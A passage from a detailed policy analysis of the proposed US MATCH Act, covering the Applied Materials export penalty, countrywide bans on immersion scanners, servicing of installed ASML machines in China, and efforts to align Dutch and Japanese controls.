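A countrywide ban could increase stockpiling at first, because every Chinese buyer would have a reason to order before the deadline. ASML sold more than half of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. If Chinese buyers took half of ASML's usual output, or 65 scanners a year, they would receive about 27 in 150 days and 53 in 300 days, even without speeding up their orders. The April substitute allows at most 300 days, including the waiver.

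Before the deadline, BIS could publish its rules or write to individual suppliers, and the Dutch government could refuse licences. But the spring texts require a report on efforts to prevent stockpiling only if officials use the waiver to extend the deadline.

### What the Applied Materials case shows

The $252.5 million penalty against Applied Materials is weaker evidence for a countrywide ban than its size suggests, because the company knew who its customer was, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

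The case concerned ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied had built the main parts of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions, Applied began planning to finish some of the work in South Korea. On 25 September BIS told the company that it needed a licence to ship certain items to SMIC. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

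Workers in Massachusetts partly built the equipment, then sent it to South Korea with the remaining parts. Applied's subsidiary and a contractor finished and tested it there, and the subsidiary then shipped it to SMIC. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied sent equipment for 54 implanters, worth $118 million. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each.

Applied's trade staff believed that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. That test comes from customs law and is not part of US export rules. BIS concluded that the equipment was still American because production had started in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there. Applied admitted the conduct. The penalty was twice the value of the goods and the second-highest in the agency's history, according to BIS (2026). Applied must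 also carry out two audits, and it could lose its export privileges for three years if it fails to complete them or pay the penalty.

Applied could have made the same mistake under a countrywide ban, because it was wrong about whether US rules covered the equipment. The equipment also falls under control number 3B991, which is not on the April substitute's fixed list. The bill's separate ban on supplying advanced factories would have been more useful, because it would cover even foreign machines with any controlled American content. Applied would then have gained nothing by finishing the work in South Korea.

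The case supports the sponsors' concerns in other ways. After BIS listed SMIC, Applied kept shipping products to SMIC affiliates that were not on the list, and BIS did not charge it for those shipments. Applied also had strong reasons to read the rules in its own favor, because it feared losing $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business to foreign competitors. The penalty came three and a half years after the last attempted shipment, too late to take the equipment away from SMIC.

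### The objections, and how supporters answer them

**Genuine civilian buyers would lose access.** A countrywide ban blocks sales to the new company in the example whether it makes car chips or is a front for its neighbour. How serious this is depends on how many buyers are fronts and how well officials can recognise them. The table compares two invented cases, each with 100 applications and officials who wrongly refuse 10% of genuine buyers.

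| | Few fronts, good checks | Many fronts, poor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fronts among the applicants | 10 | 50 |
| Share of fronts that officials detect | 70% | 30% |
| Fronts that get a licence | 3 | 35 |
| Genuine buyers that get a licence | 81 | 45 |
| Genuine buyers a ban would shut out for each extra front it stopped | 27 | 1.3 |

The ban looks excessive in the first case and much easier to defend in the second. The House committee's data cannot show which is closer to reality, because they cover revenue and ownership but not how many buyers lied about their plans. Even in the first case, someone might support the ban if the three fronts were buying machines for an important AI chip factory.

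Supporters also reply that some ordinary chips are themselves a target. The House committee wants countrywide bans to cover equipment for "foundational" chips, which it defines as logic chips above the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and up to 40 nanometres. It notes that weapons and surveillance systems use such chips. It also reports that state-owned companies accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and argues that the Communist Party can direct those companies to serve its goals.

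This reply gives the ban a broader purpose. Someone who wants only to limit China's AI chips could accept the evidence about Huawei's network and still see no reason to block a car-chip factory. State ownership is also a poor guide to what a factory makes, since cities and provinces invest in ordinary manufacturing too. The Chinese government denounced the US measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report published as legislators were moving to add the measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

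**A ban would leave officials less room for judgement.** Under case-by-case licensing, they can approve a harmless sale or attach conditions to a doubtful one. They also learn from applications what Chinese factories want to buy. Applied Materials alone sought more than 100 licences for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. Exporters would have little reason to apply if a ban meant certain refusal.

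Supporters reply that this judgement is only as reliable as the information behind it, and that BIS used its discretion to let sales to SMIC continue. Licence conditions also have limited value if officials cannot inspect the factory. The presumption of denial in the April substitute partly meets the objection, but the policy of denial in the March and Senate texts does not.

**The United States would give up a bargaining chip.** A president can threaten a ban or offer to lift one only while the decision is his to make. BIS, for example, suspended the affiliates rule in return for a Chinese concession. Under the MATCH Act, BIS could not offer to drop the ban on immersion scanners in a similar deal, because the only waiver in the spring texts extends a deadline. Officials could offer individual licences under the April substitute, but that would be a much smaller concession.

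Some supporters would count this as an advantage, because it would stop a president from trading away a security measure for a commercial benefit. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire called these controls one of the most powerful tools US policymakers have in the technological competition with China. The House committee adds that the threat of a cut-off will lose its force once China can make both advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

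However, that argument can also support continued sales. A country that relies on imported machines has something to lose if relations worsen, and a complete ban can no longer be used as a threat once it is imposed. The committee answers that Beijing is already determined to replace foreign suppliers, so selling to China would not preserve its dependence for long. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the threat of a ban is more useful the longer China would need to replace ASML.

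### Factories that foreign companies already own

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing and Shanghai. A ban without an exemption would stop these companies from replacing old equipment or moving to newer processes at those plants, even though their home governments are US partners.

The spring House texts therefore exempt a factory from the countrywide control if it exists when the act becomes law and if the company that owns and operates it and that company's ultimate parent are both headquartered outside the countries of concern. The December defence bill keeps the exemption, and Busan Ilbo reports that Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing factories are likely to be exempt from the new control. TSMC's also appear to qualify, since the spring texts count Hong Kong and Macau as part of China but do not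 mention Taiwan.

The MATCH Act would exempt these factories from its new ban, but existing US licence requirements for equipment would still apply. For 2026, BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences in place of their old standing authorisation, and TSMC received one for Nanjing. The companies therefore have to plan their purchases a year at a time and cannot be sure that BIS will renew its approval.

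The wording could also cause disputes about expansion. If SK Hynix added a production line to an existing building, the factory would probably still qualify. A new building on the same site is a harder case. If officials counted it as part of the old factory, a company could greatly increase its capacity in China under the exemption. If they counted it as a new factory, the company might be unable to equip a building it had already paid for. SK Hynix's request for approval to expand a Chinese plant suggests this question could arise soon.

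Joint ventures raise a similar problem, because the texts do not specify whether a factory still belongs to a foreign company if a Chinese city owns 40% of it. The headquarters test does prevent a company from qualifying just by registering abroad. SMIC, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Shanghai.

Exempt factories could also become a source of machines for Chinese companies. The countrywide control covers transfers within China, so Samsung would need a licence to sell a used scanner to a Chinese company. It is less clear whether a foreign company would need one to sell an entire subsidiary. The factory would lose its exemption for future purchases, but the subsidiary would still own its machines, and officials would have to decide whether a change of shareholders counted as a transfer. An equipment ban would also do little to stop experienced staff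 from leaving for Chinese companies.

Under the exemption, Samsung could seek a licence for a new immersion scanner in Xi'an, while a Chinese company making much simpler chips nearby would normally be refused one. So would a foreign company that wanted to open its first factory in China.

### The separate cut-off for advanced factories and toolmakers

The countrywide control covers only listed machines, but an advanced factory needs hundreds of others. The MATCH Act would therefore also restrict almost all supplies to certain facilities, including foreign goods that US rules can cover.

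The April substitute would apply this cut-off to:

- factories in countries of concern that make advanced-node chips, except existing foreign-owned ones;
- facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, which the bill identifies by referring to an earlier defence law, where US end-user or end-use controls already applied on 1 January 2026;
- facilities of any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.

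It is not entirely clear whether the wording for SMIC, CXMT and YMTC covers their older factories. If the condition about existing controls applies to the company, a restriction on one advanced CXMT production line might mean that all of CXMT's facilities are covered. If it applies to each facility, CXMT's factories for older chips might not be covered. The question matters less for SMIC and YMTC, which are on the Entity List.

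The March draft was much broader. It also named Huawei and Hua Hong, and covered any facility that had ever been under common ownership with a named company or a Chinese toolmaker. The Shenzhen investment company that owns PXW, SwaySure and PST also owns the toolmaker SiCarrier, so the draft would have covered all three chipmakers through SiCarrier alone. If officials had treated the Chinese state as a single owner, the rule could have covered most of the country's state-owned chip factories.

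The March draft could have undermined the exemption for foreign companies. Its facility ban covered the facilities of any company that had a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, and did not repeat the exemption. If Samsung had signed such an agreement with NAURA, its Xi'an factory could have remained exempt from the countrywide control but lost nearly all its supplies under the facility ban. The April substitute removed such links as grounds for coverage, which made the ban more predictable but easier for a related company to avoid.

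Restricting toolmakers serves a different purpose from restricting chip factories. A ban on finished machines would give China's scanner and etcher companies more customers, and those companies still buy foreign parts. Cutting off the parts is meant to stop them from using American and allied components to replace the banned machines. The House committee also fears that SwaySure, PST and other related factories will use their foreign machines to help SiCarrier improve its own.

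The next table shows how the two bans would work together under the April substitute. It compares an immersion scanner with an ordinary ion implanter that is not on the countrywide list. "Blocked" means officials would normally refuse a licence. Other US rules might still apply where the table shows no new restriction.

| Buyer in China | Immersion scanner | Ordinary ion implanter |
|---|---|---|
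| SMIC's advanced factory | Blocked by both bans | Blocked by the factory cut-off |
| New Chinese company making 28-nanometre chips | Blocked by the countrywide ban | No new restriction |
| Samsung's existing factory in Xi'an | No new restriction | No new restriction |
| Foreign company's new factory for older chips | Blocked by the countrywide ban | No new restriction |
| Chinese toolmaker | Blocked by both bans | Blocked by the factory cut-off |

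The new company next to the advanced factory would not get an immersion scanner, whatever it told ASML. It could still buy ordinary implanters, etchers and cleaning machines, and use them to process its neighbour's wafers. To stop that, officials would have to show that the company was making advanced chips or was an affiliate of SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. They would have the same trouble proving this as they do today, but a mistake would do less damage because neither factory could buy another immersion scanner.

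## Deciding what happens to machines already installed

A ban on sales would leave Chinese factories with the scanners they already own, which can work for decades. Legislators also have to decide whether ASML may keep repairing them. Cutting off repairs could reduce Chinese chip production sooner than a ban on new machines, but it might also help China learn to build its own scanners.

### How many machines there are

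Published figures differ mainly because they count different things. ASML had installed about 1,400 machines in China by November 2023, according to *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), for which TMTPost interviewed the company's China president, Shen Bo. That total includes measuring equipment and older scanners as well as immersion machines. The figure of 600 in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) came from a mistranslation. An ASML representative explained in a correction to the article that the company hoped to be able to build 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world.

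The estimates for immersion scanners alone are close together. The Center for Technology & Statecraft counted 343 deliveries to China since 2012, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). These include 270 NXT:1980i, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i scanners, which leaves 45 of other models. @lithos_graphein, the lithography engineer who opposes the MATCH Act, estimates that about 350 are in operation. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of more than 300.

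These totals are less certain than their agreement suggests. ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to check the count by model, and nobody outside the industry knows how many of the machines still work. WinFuture describes the 343 machines both as ones that Chinese chipmakers own and as deliveries to China. The second description would include scanners at Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there.

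Chinese companies bought much of this equipment recently. The Center for Technology & Statecraft estimates that they bought 179 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 2025, at an average price of about €65 million. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supports the figure for 2024 with a separate calculation. It multiplies ASML's 129 immersion deliveries that year by China's 70% share and gets about 90. If the estimate of 179 is right, China had at most 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, or about 12% of Shen's 1,400 machines.

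### What keeps a scanner working

The laser wears out fastest. Each pulse comes from an electrical discharge in a chamber of gas, which erodes the electrodes and contaminates the gas. A rough calculation shows how hard a busy scanner works its laser:

pulses per day = wafers per day × patches per wafer × pulses per patch = 6,000 × 100 × 300 = 180 million

If a chamber lasted 40 billion pulses, the fab would have to replace it after about seven months. The lifetime and the number of pulses per patch are illustrative assumptions, but the result fits the American Enterprise Institute's statement that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, is one of its main suppliers of light sources, so US rules can apply to many of the replacement parts.

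Other parts age more slowly. Ultraviolet light damages lenses and mirrors, the tables that carry the wafers lose their flatness, and sensors drift. The nozzle that holds the water in place has to stay clean, because a stray droplet or bubble can ruin a pattern.

After fitting a new part, engineers must still print test wafers, measure the errors and adjust the machine until its patterns line up with those from the fab's other scanners. They rely on ASML's software to control the machine and diagnose faults. A fab's own staff can do some of this work, but ASML's engineers have seen the same fault on many machines and can consult the machines' designers.

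### How long a scanner could last without ASML

Nobody has published measurements of how modern immersion scanners perform without their maker's support. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, expects the fleet to deteriorate sharply within a year of losing routine maintenance, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025). That is plausible for a scanner that gets no replacement parts, but less convincing for a fleet whose owners have stocked up on spares and can buy more elsewhere.

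The Financial Times found that Chinese fabs were already improving older scanners with wafer stages, optics and sensors from sources other than ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Some parts came from scanners that other companies had dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them. This shows that fabs can make some repairs without ASML's help, but independent engineers might still be unable to maintain hundreds of scanners.

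Fabs could also take parts from their own broken machines. Suppose 30% of scanners failed each year, and each dismantled scanner supplied enough parts to repair two other broken ones. A third of the failures would then be permanent, and the fleet would shrink by 10% a year instead of 30%. This works best when machines fail for different reasons. It would not help much with laser chambers, because a chamber from another busy scanner would be just as worn.

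A scanner would probably become too inaccurate for some work before it broke down completely. NXT:1980i scanners normally agree with one another to within 2.5 nanometres, and a 7-nanometre process can tolerate a total error of about 3.5 nanometres. An extra two nanometres of drift could therefore make a scanner useless for the finest layers, though it could still print most 28-nanometre patterns. If every machine aged at the same rate, advanced chips would suffer first, but a company would send its best parts and engineers to its advanced lines and leave its other factories short of both.

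### What happened when American suppliers left

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up, was preparing to produce DRAM when BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that was developing Jinhua's technology, suspended its work with Jinhua. By early 2019 Jinhua was reportedly preparing to halt production. The company survived, but CXMT became China's main DRAM maker.

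YMTC coped much better after October 2022, when new US rules limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. Lam Research and KLA stopped servicing and installing machines at YMTC. The company's expansion slowed and it cut jobs, but it kept its existing lines running. Its chip with about 270 working layers shows that its technology had recovered by early 2025. The chip does not show how much production YMTC lost in the meantime or what the new chips cost to make.

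The main difference is that Jinhua lost its suppliers before it had a working process, while YMTC already had experienced staff and factories in volume production. SMIC's position today is much closer to YMTC's. Jinhua had also lost its technology partner, so its collapse can't be blamed on the loss of servicing alone.

Neither case shows the effect of a service ban that covered ASML, which would be a much harsher test. In October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its European and Asian engineers could continue. ASML could therefore still service YMTC's scanners, even as YMTC lost help with its American etching and inspection machines.

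### Leave servicing alone, license it or forbid it

Governments could choose among several rules:

| Rule | What ASML could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Repair and upgrade any scanner | Fabs could keep making advanced chips on their existing machines |
| Licences with conditions | Carry out basic repairs | Officials would struggle to tell a repair from an upgrade |
| Ban at advanced factories | Serve other factories | Owners could move parts between factories |
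| Ban for capable machines | Serve dry scanners and less accurate immersion models | Factories making ordinary chips would lose service too |

The Dutch government already uses licences to control servicing. According to *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024), it planned in August 2024 not to renew ASML's permits to maintain its best immersion scanners in China and supply parts for them. Tom's Hardware later reported, in its account of the upgrades, that ASML could still provide basic maintenance but could not improve a scanner's performance beyond narrow limits.

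That distinction is hard to apply. If ASML replaces a worn wafer stage with the current model, the scanner may align layers better than it did when new. Officials could require ASML to fit an identical old part, but that part may have gone out of production years ago. They could instead limit how accurately the scanner aligns layers after each repair, but the fab might then improve the alignment with its own software.

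A ban limited to advanced factories, which the Center for Technology & Statecraft recommends, would spare most makers of ordinary chips. But owners of neighbouring fabs, like those in the previous section's example, could evade it. ASML could legally deliver a laser chamber to the car-chip factory, and workers could fit it to a scanner next door. A chamber is much easier to move than a scanner. ASML could reduce the risk by requiring the factory to return the worn chamber and checking its serial number, but it would still have to trust the factory's account of where the new one went.

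The American Enterprise Institute wants to avoid this problem by basing the rule on the machine's capability, regardless of who operates it. If the limit covered the NXT:1980i and newer models, 298 of the 343 scanners would lose service. Many of those 298 probably make only ordinary chips. The MATCH Act's March and Senate texts are at least as broad, because they cover every immersion scanner in China outside the exempt foreign-owned factories.

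The exemption matters because Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants also depend on outside engineers, as The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment* points out. The exemption would create another possible source of parts, though the two companies would risk their own supplies if they passed any on.

### The case for cutting service

A service ban could shrink China's fleet of scanners, whereas a sales ban would only stop it from growing. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, concludes in *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) that the service restriction matters more than the ban on new equipment. The following table shows why. It starts with 343 working scanners and assumes that, without a ban, China would keep buying 89 a year, which is how many NXT:1980i machines it reportedly bought in 2025.

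| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and service continue | 432 | 610 |
| Sales ban only | 343 | 343 |
| Both banned, 10% of scanners lost each year | 309 | 250 |
| Both banned, 30% lost each year | 240 | 118 |

The figure in the first row is probably too high, because China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33% in 2025 to about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese companies are already buying fewer new scanners, a sales ban would block fewer purchases, and the treatment of existing machines matters more.

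However, fewer scanners would not necessarily mean fewer AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute reports that Huawei wants 1.6 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026. If each wafer holds 70 dies and 30% of them work, Huawei would need about 76,000 wafers a year, or 6,300 a month. Two immersion scanners could process that many, based on the middle estimates used earlier for 7-nanometre chips.

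The true number is higher, since Huawei also needs phone processors and a fab needs spare capacity. But even 20 scanners would be only 6% of the fleet. If SMIC could keep those 20 accurate by taking parts and engineers from elsewhere, a service ban might shut down many ordinary production lines before it had much effect on AI processors. The ban would limit AI chips sooner if all the scanners needed a part or software that only ASML could provide.

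### Would abandoned scanners teach China to build its own?

The strongest objection comes from @lithos_graphein, who values the fleet at more than $25 billion and compares leaving it behind to leaving 350 B-21 stealth bombers in China. He argues that if ASML had to leave, the state-backed toolmaker Aishengna could take over servicing, examine the scanners part by part and collect the data they produce.

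He considers the data more valuable than the hardware. Scanners constantly log their own behavior, and he writes that "even the fabs running these tools can't see" much of this information. ASML uses it to find faults in production and improve the next machine. A toolmaker with a scanner but not its data might copy the shape of a wafer stage without learning why it vibrated under certain conditions or how ASML fixed the problem. He expects that access to the data would let Chinese companies build the restricted machines themselves, making export controls irrelevant.

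His argument about hardware is weaker. Chinese companies own these scanners and could take one apart today. They would lose a machine worth about €65 million and might lose ASML's cooperation, but Aishengna's state-owned backers could bear that. A service ban would leave owners with less to lose, because a broken scanner that nobody could repair would be worth little.

China's work on EUV suggests that copying a tool's hardware is not enough to reproduce the tool. TrendForce cited reports from late 2025 that Chinese engineers had built an EUV prototype by reverse-engineering older ASML equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, the prototype had not produced any working chips by August 2026. Engineers can measure a lens, but they also need to know how to polish it, which suppliers can repeat the work and how to keep thousands of parts stable together. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography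 and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discussed these difficulties after the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China.

The part about data is harder to answer, because dismantling one scanner does not yield years of records from hundreds of working ones. But ASML's departure would not automatically make those records readable. If ASML encrypts them or stores the important parts in the Netherlands, Aishengna would still have to break the protection or collect its own measurements. It could add sensors to the abandoned scanners, but those machines would be deteriorating while it measured them.

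How much China would gain from abandoned machines also depends on what it can achieve without them. UBS analysts think its lithography programme is roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. They forecast two to five years for immersion scanners, in which case abandoned machines would save Chinese toolmakers a few years at most. The engineer thinks China will take much longer, partly because he expects continued ASML sales to keep local rivals out of the market. If he is right, a service ban would give China a much larger advantage.

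John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the MATCH Act and chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, shares the engineer's worry but draws the opposite conclusion. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out. If Chinese companies are going to learn from the scanners whatever ASML does, continued service only helps them keep making chips in the meantime. His committee also wants countrywide controls on components and consumables, which would cover many repair parts.

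ASML has defended its right to service the machines it sells. In 2024, its chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, acknowledged that the company could not use restricted American parts on a limited number of Chinese systems, but said "we can install and service" the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. Under the strictest texts, ASML would have to stop this work for nearly all its immersion customers in China. It could also face penalties there, since IO+ reports that foreign companies can be punished under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

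### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful information is in ASML's service records, which would show how often each part fails, how many faults local staff repair without help and how quickly overlay drifts between visits. Governments could ask for these figures in confidence before deciding on a ban. The case for cutting service would be much stronger if most scanners needed a part that only ASML can supply every few months, but weak if fabs could keep a few dozen scanners accurate for five years with stored parts.

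The 28 NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i scanners in China are the closest thing to a test of how restricting service affects installed machines, because the Dutch government reportedly restricted service for ASML's best models first. Officials could compare how often these scanners break down, and how accurate their overlay is, with the NXT:1980i machines that ASML still maintains normally. The comparison could mislead, because fabs probably give their newest scanners the most demanding work and the best local engineers.

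To judge the risk of handing over technology, governments would need to know what data remain on a scanner after ASML's engineers leave and whether anyone else can read them. ASML could test this by giving independent engineers a used scanner without passwords or service software and seeing what they recovered. It would also support the objection if Aishengna's scanners improved fastest at fabs where its engineers also repaired ASML machines, especially if those scanners began to use ASML's methods for correcting errors.

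## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to apply the same ban

No American company makes immersion scanners. ASML builds them in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan, so a ban on sales by American companies alone would miss the main item on the list. The United States can ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse the sales, or it can claim authority over the machines. The MATCH Act would start with talks and use US law if the talks failed.

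### Where the rules differ in late 2026

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all require licences to export many kinds of chipmaking equipment. They differ more in how they treat applications, and in whether they also restrict particular buyers and the work of suppliers' staff.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that need a licence for any Chinese buyer | The most advanced tools for most production steps | Newer immersion scanners, some deposition and measuring tools | More than 20 types of tool, including some for lithography |
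| Usual decision | Refusal for advanced factories, otherwise often case by case | Case by case | Individual decision, no explicit ban |
| Extra limits on named chipmakers | Entity List | Nothing as extensive | Nothing as extensive |
| Work by the supplier's staff | Americans need a licence to support advanced production | Basic repairs allowed, upgrades limited | No general limit like the American one |

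The widest gap is in servicing, according to *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Capstone. Suri adds that the Biden administration put heavy diplomatic pressure on the allies but did not achieve full alignment.

American toolmakers call the gap unfair because it can move their sales to foreign competitors without keeping the machines out of China. Lam Research, for example, stopped servicing YMTC in October 2022. Its main competitor in etching, Tokyo Electron, needs a Japanese licence only for machines on Japan's list. If YMTC wanted an unlisted etcher, Tokyo Electron might be able to sell and maintain it when Lam could do neither. Applied Materials worried about losing SMIC's business in the same way.

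The complaint is reasonable for etching and deposition, where companies from all three countries compete for the same orders. It does not apply to immersion lithography, where ASML has no American competitor, so the case for stopping ASML's sales has to be based on security.

### From talks to US controls

The April substitute from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the steps in the most detail. On the day the act became law, American officials would begin talks with each "allied supplier country", asking for countrywide controls on the listed machines and a near-total cut-off of China's advanced factories and toolmakers. The officials would have until day 90 to finish their first review of which other machines and factories to cover, so the allies could be negotiating over an incomplete list for up to three months.

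The substitute offers countries no incentives to act, but on day 120 Congress would receive a report on the talks. The report would name the countries that had not acted and assess what "additional incentives" might persuade them.

By day 240, officials would have to certify that all allied supplier countries had implemented both sets of controls, or give Congress a list of those that had not. (The December text reportedly gives 150 days for the US rules.) A signed agreement would not count as implementation if the Dutch regulation had yet to take effect, although officials could then use the waiver to allow up to 60 more days.

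The "all" requirement could also be hard to meet, because an allied supplier country is any country outside the countries of concern that makes a chokepoint machine or component. Germany might qualify because Zeiss makes ASML's lenses. If the final law keeps this definition and covers thermocompression bonders, as the December text reportedly does, South Korea could qualify because Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading maker of them.

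If certification failed, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to machines from the countries on the list. Countries that had applied the same ban would mostly be exempt, but the licence requirement for servicing machines at advanced factories could also cover their companies. If the Netherlands complied and Japan did not, ASML might still need American permission to repair a scanner at SMIC until US officials lifted the requirement for Dutch exports.

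An ally could have the US controls lifted by adopting its own. US officials would then monitor how the ally applied them. If they decided that it had materially weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", they would have 60 days to reimpose the US controls. The Dutch government could therefore keep licensing exports itself, but the US controls would return if it approved too many.

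The substitute would let the Dutch government comply without announcing a ban, because it accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The government already requires licences for the more accurate immersion scanners and could refuse most applications for China. It would need a new rule only for older immersion scanners and for most of the equipment going to advanced factories.

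### Four ways to reach an ASML scanner

Suppose the deadline has passed and the Netherlands has not matched the ban. ASML wants to sell an NXT:1980i for €65 million to an independent Chinese company that makes 28-nanometre chips, and the Dutch government has granted a licence. The scanner's light source comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California.

The first way to stop the sale is to count the scanner's American parts. If the light source and other controlled American parts cost €6.5 million, they make up 10% of the scanner's value. That is below the usual 25% de minimis threshold for China, so this rule would not cover the scanner. With a threshold of zero, a single controlled part would bring the scanner under the rule. A part is controlled, roughly, if it would itself need a US licence to go to China. If the light source doesn't need one, BIS would first have to restrict it, which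 it could do by listing deep ultraviolet light sources as chokepoint components.

The foreign direct product rule can cover a machine that has no American parts. If ASML replaced the Cymer light source with one from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, the scanner would still contain many chips in its motors, sensors and computers, and BIS presumes that American equipment helped to make each of them. The rule doesn't currently apply to ASML because BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan in December 2024 as countries "capable of imposing such controls themselves", a phrase Suri quotes. BIS would have to remove that exemption to use the rule against ASML.

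A third method is to restrict the light source instead of the scanner. BIS could let Cymer ship light sources to the Netherlands only on condition that nobody installs them in machines bound for China, and could apply the same condition to replacement laser chambers. For machines already in China, the substitute also suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that bars companies from servicing or dealing in goods they know were involved in an export violation. This would be a doubtful basis for stopping repairs to scanners that ASML sold lawfully, unless the owner had since broken a rule, for instance by moving one to a prohibited factory.

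Finally, BIS would write to the chief executives of companies that make chokepoint machines and components, describing the new controls and the penalties. An executive who had received a letter would find it hard to claim ignorance of the rules, though the letters would not extend US authority to any more goods. If BIS set the fine at twice the value of the goods, as it did in the Applied Materials case, the fine for one scanner would be €130 million. People who break the rules wilfully can also go to prison. Under the substitute, BIS would also send the letters to toolmakers in China, where they would probably have little effect.

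### Would the controls hold?

ASML would have little chance of stopping the controls in an American court, because Congress would have authorised the rules explicitly and the spring texts exclude most judicial review. European governments do not accept that the United States can control a Dutch company's sale to a Chinese company just because the tool contains a chip made with an American machine, wherever the chip factory is. The restriction on light sources is easier to defend because it governs goods exported from the United States.

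A similar dispute arose in June 1982, when the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Several European governments told companies to honour their contracts. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its goods despite the American ban. The administration lifted the restrictions that November.

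ASML would find it harder to defy the United States today. BIS could stop shipments of Cymer's light sources at the American border without help from the Dutch authorities, and ASML might then struggle to build scanners for anyone. ASML also has American customers and staff. Even if a Dutch court protected it from penalties in the Netherlands, the court could not make BIS release the light sources. ASML would therefore probably obey, whatever the Dutch government thought of the law.

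BIS would have less leverage over Nikon, because Nikon can buy its light sources in Japan, but Nikon would still have to consider its business in the United States. Small companies that sell spare parts would be the hardest to control. BIS could presume that a Japanese valve controller contains a chip made with American equipment, but it might never learn that the controller had gone to a Chinese factory.

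Officials in Washington could also choose not to push the allies. Reiners (2026) argues in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, that even if the act passes, the White House will have discretion over how aggressively to apply it. Under the April substitute, officials could accept a fairly lenient Dutch policy as having "the same practical effect", choose the weakest of the permitted methods or approve individual licences. The substitute also states that nothing in it directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice, and a reluctant administration could cite this to justify holding back. The limits on judicial review would make it hard to sue over such a decision, though Congress could object.

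Reiners points out that ASML would still be exposed to a change of mood or president. A Chinese customer that has to plan a factory years ahead would have the same worry.

### Removing American parts

Suri warns that the act could push ASML to "design out" American technology, but expects that to be extremely difficult. How difficult depends on which rule ASML wants to avoid.

Replacing American components would be the easiest part. Gigaphoton already makes light sources for immersion scanners, but ASML would have to adapt its machines to them and prove to customers that the patterns were as good. It would also take light-source work away from its own subsidiary. The de minimis rule and the restriction on light sources would no longer apply to a scanner with no American components.

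The foreign direct product rule would still apply to ASML because of the chips in its machines. To escape it, ASML would need chips from factories that use no equipment from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA or any other American supplier, and almost no modern factories like that exist. China is working hardest to build one. A partial redesign would therefore give ASML no legal benefit under this rule.

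It could still bring a practical one, because BIS could no longer block the sale simply by holding back a part. The expiry date weakens the incentive. If a redesign took four years and the act expired after five, as in the spring House texts, ASML would have one year to earn back the cost from Chinese sales. A company that expected Congress to renew the act, or to use the same method against other countries, might still start the redesign.

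The effect is likely to be largest on new products. An engineer choosing between an American power supply and an equally good German one for a machine due in 2030 would have a reason to pick the German one, even if the finished machine still contained chips that BIS claimed to control. American component makers could lose orders without any toolmaker announcing that it had stopped buying from them. The objection that toolmakers will design out American parts is therefore sound over a decade, but ASML is unlikely to escape the ban that way in the first few years.

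### The Dutch campaign against the bill

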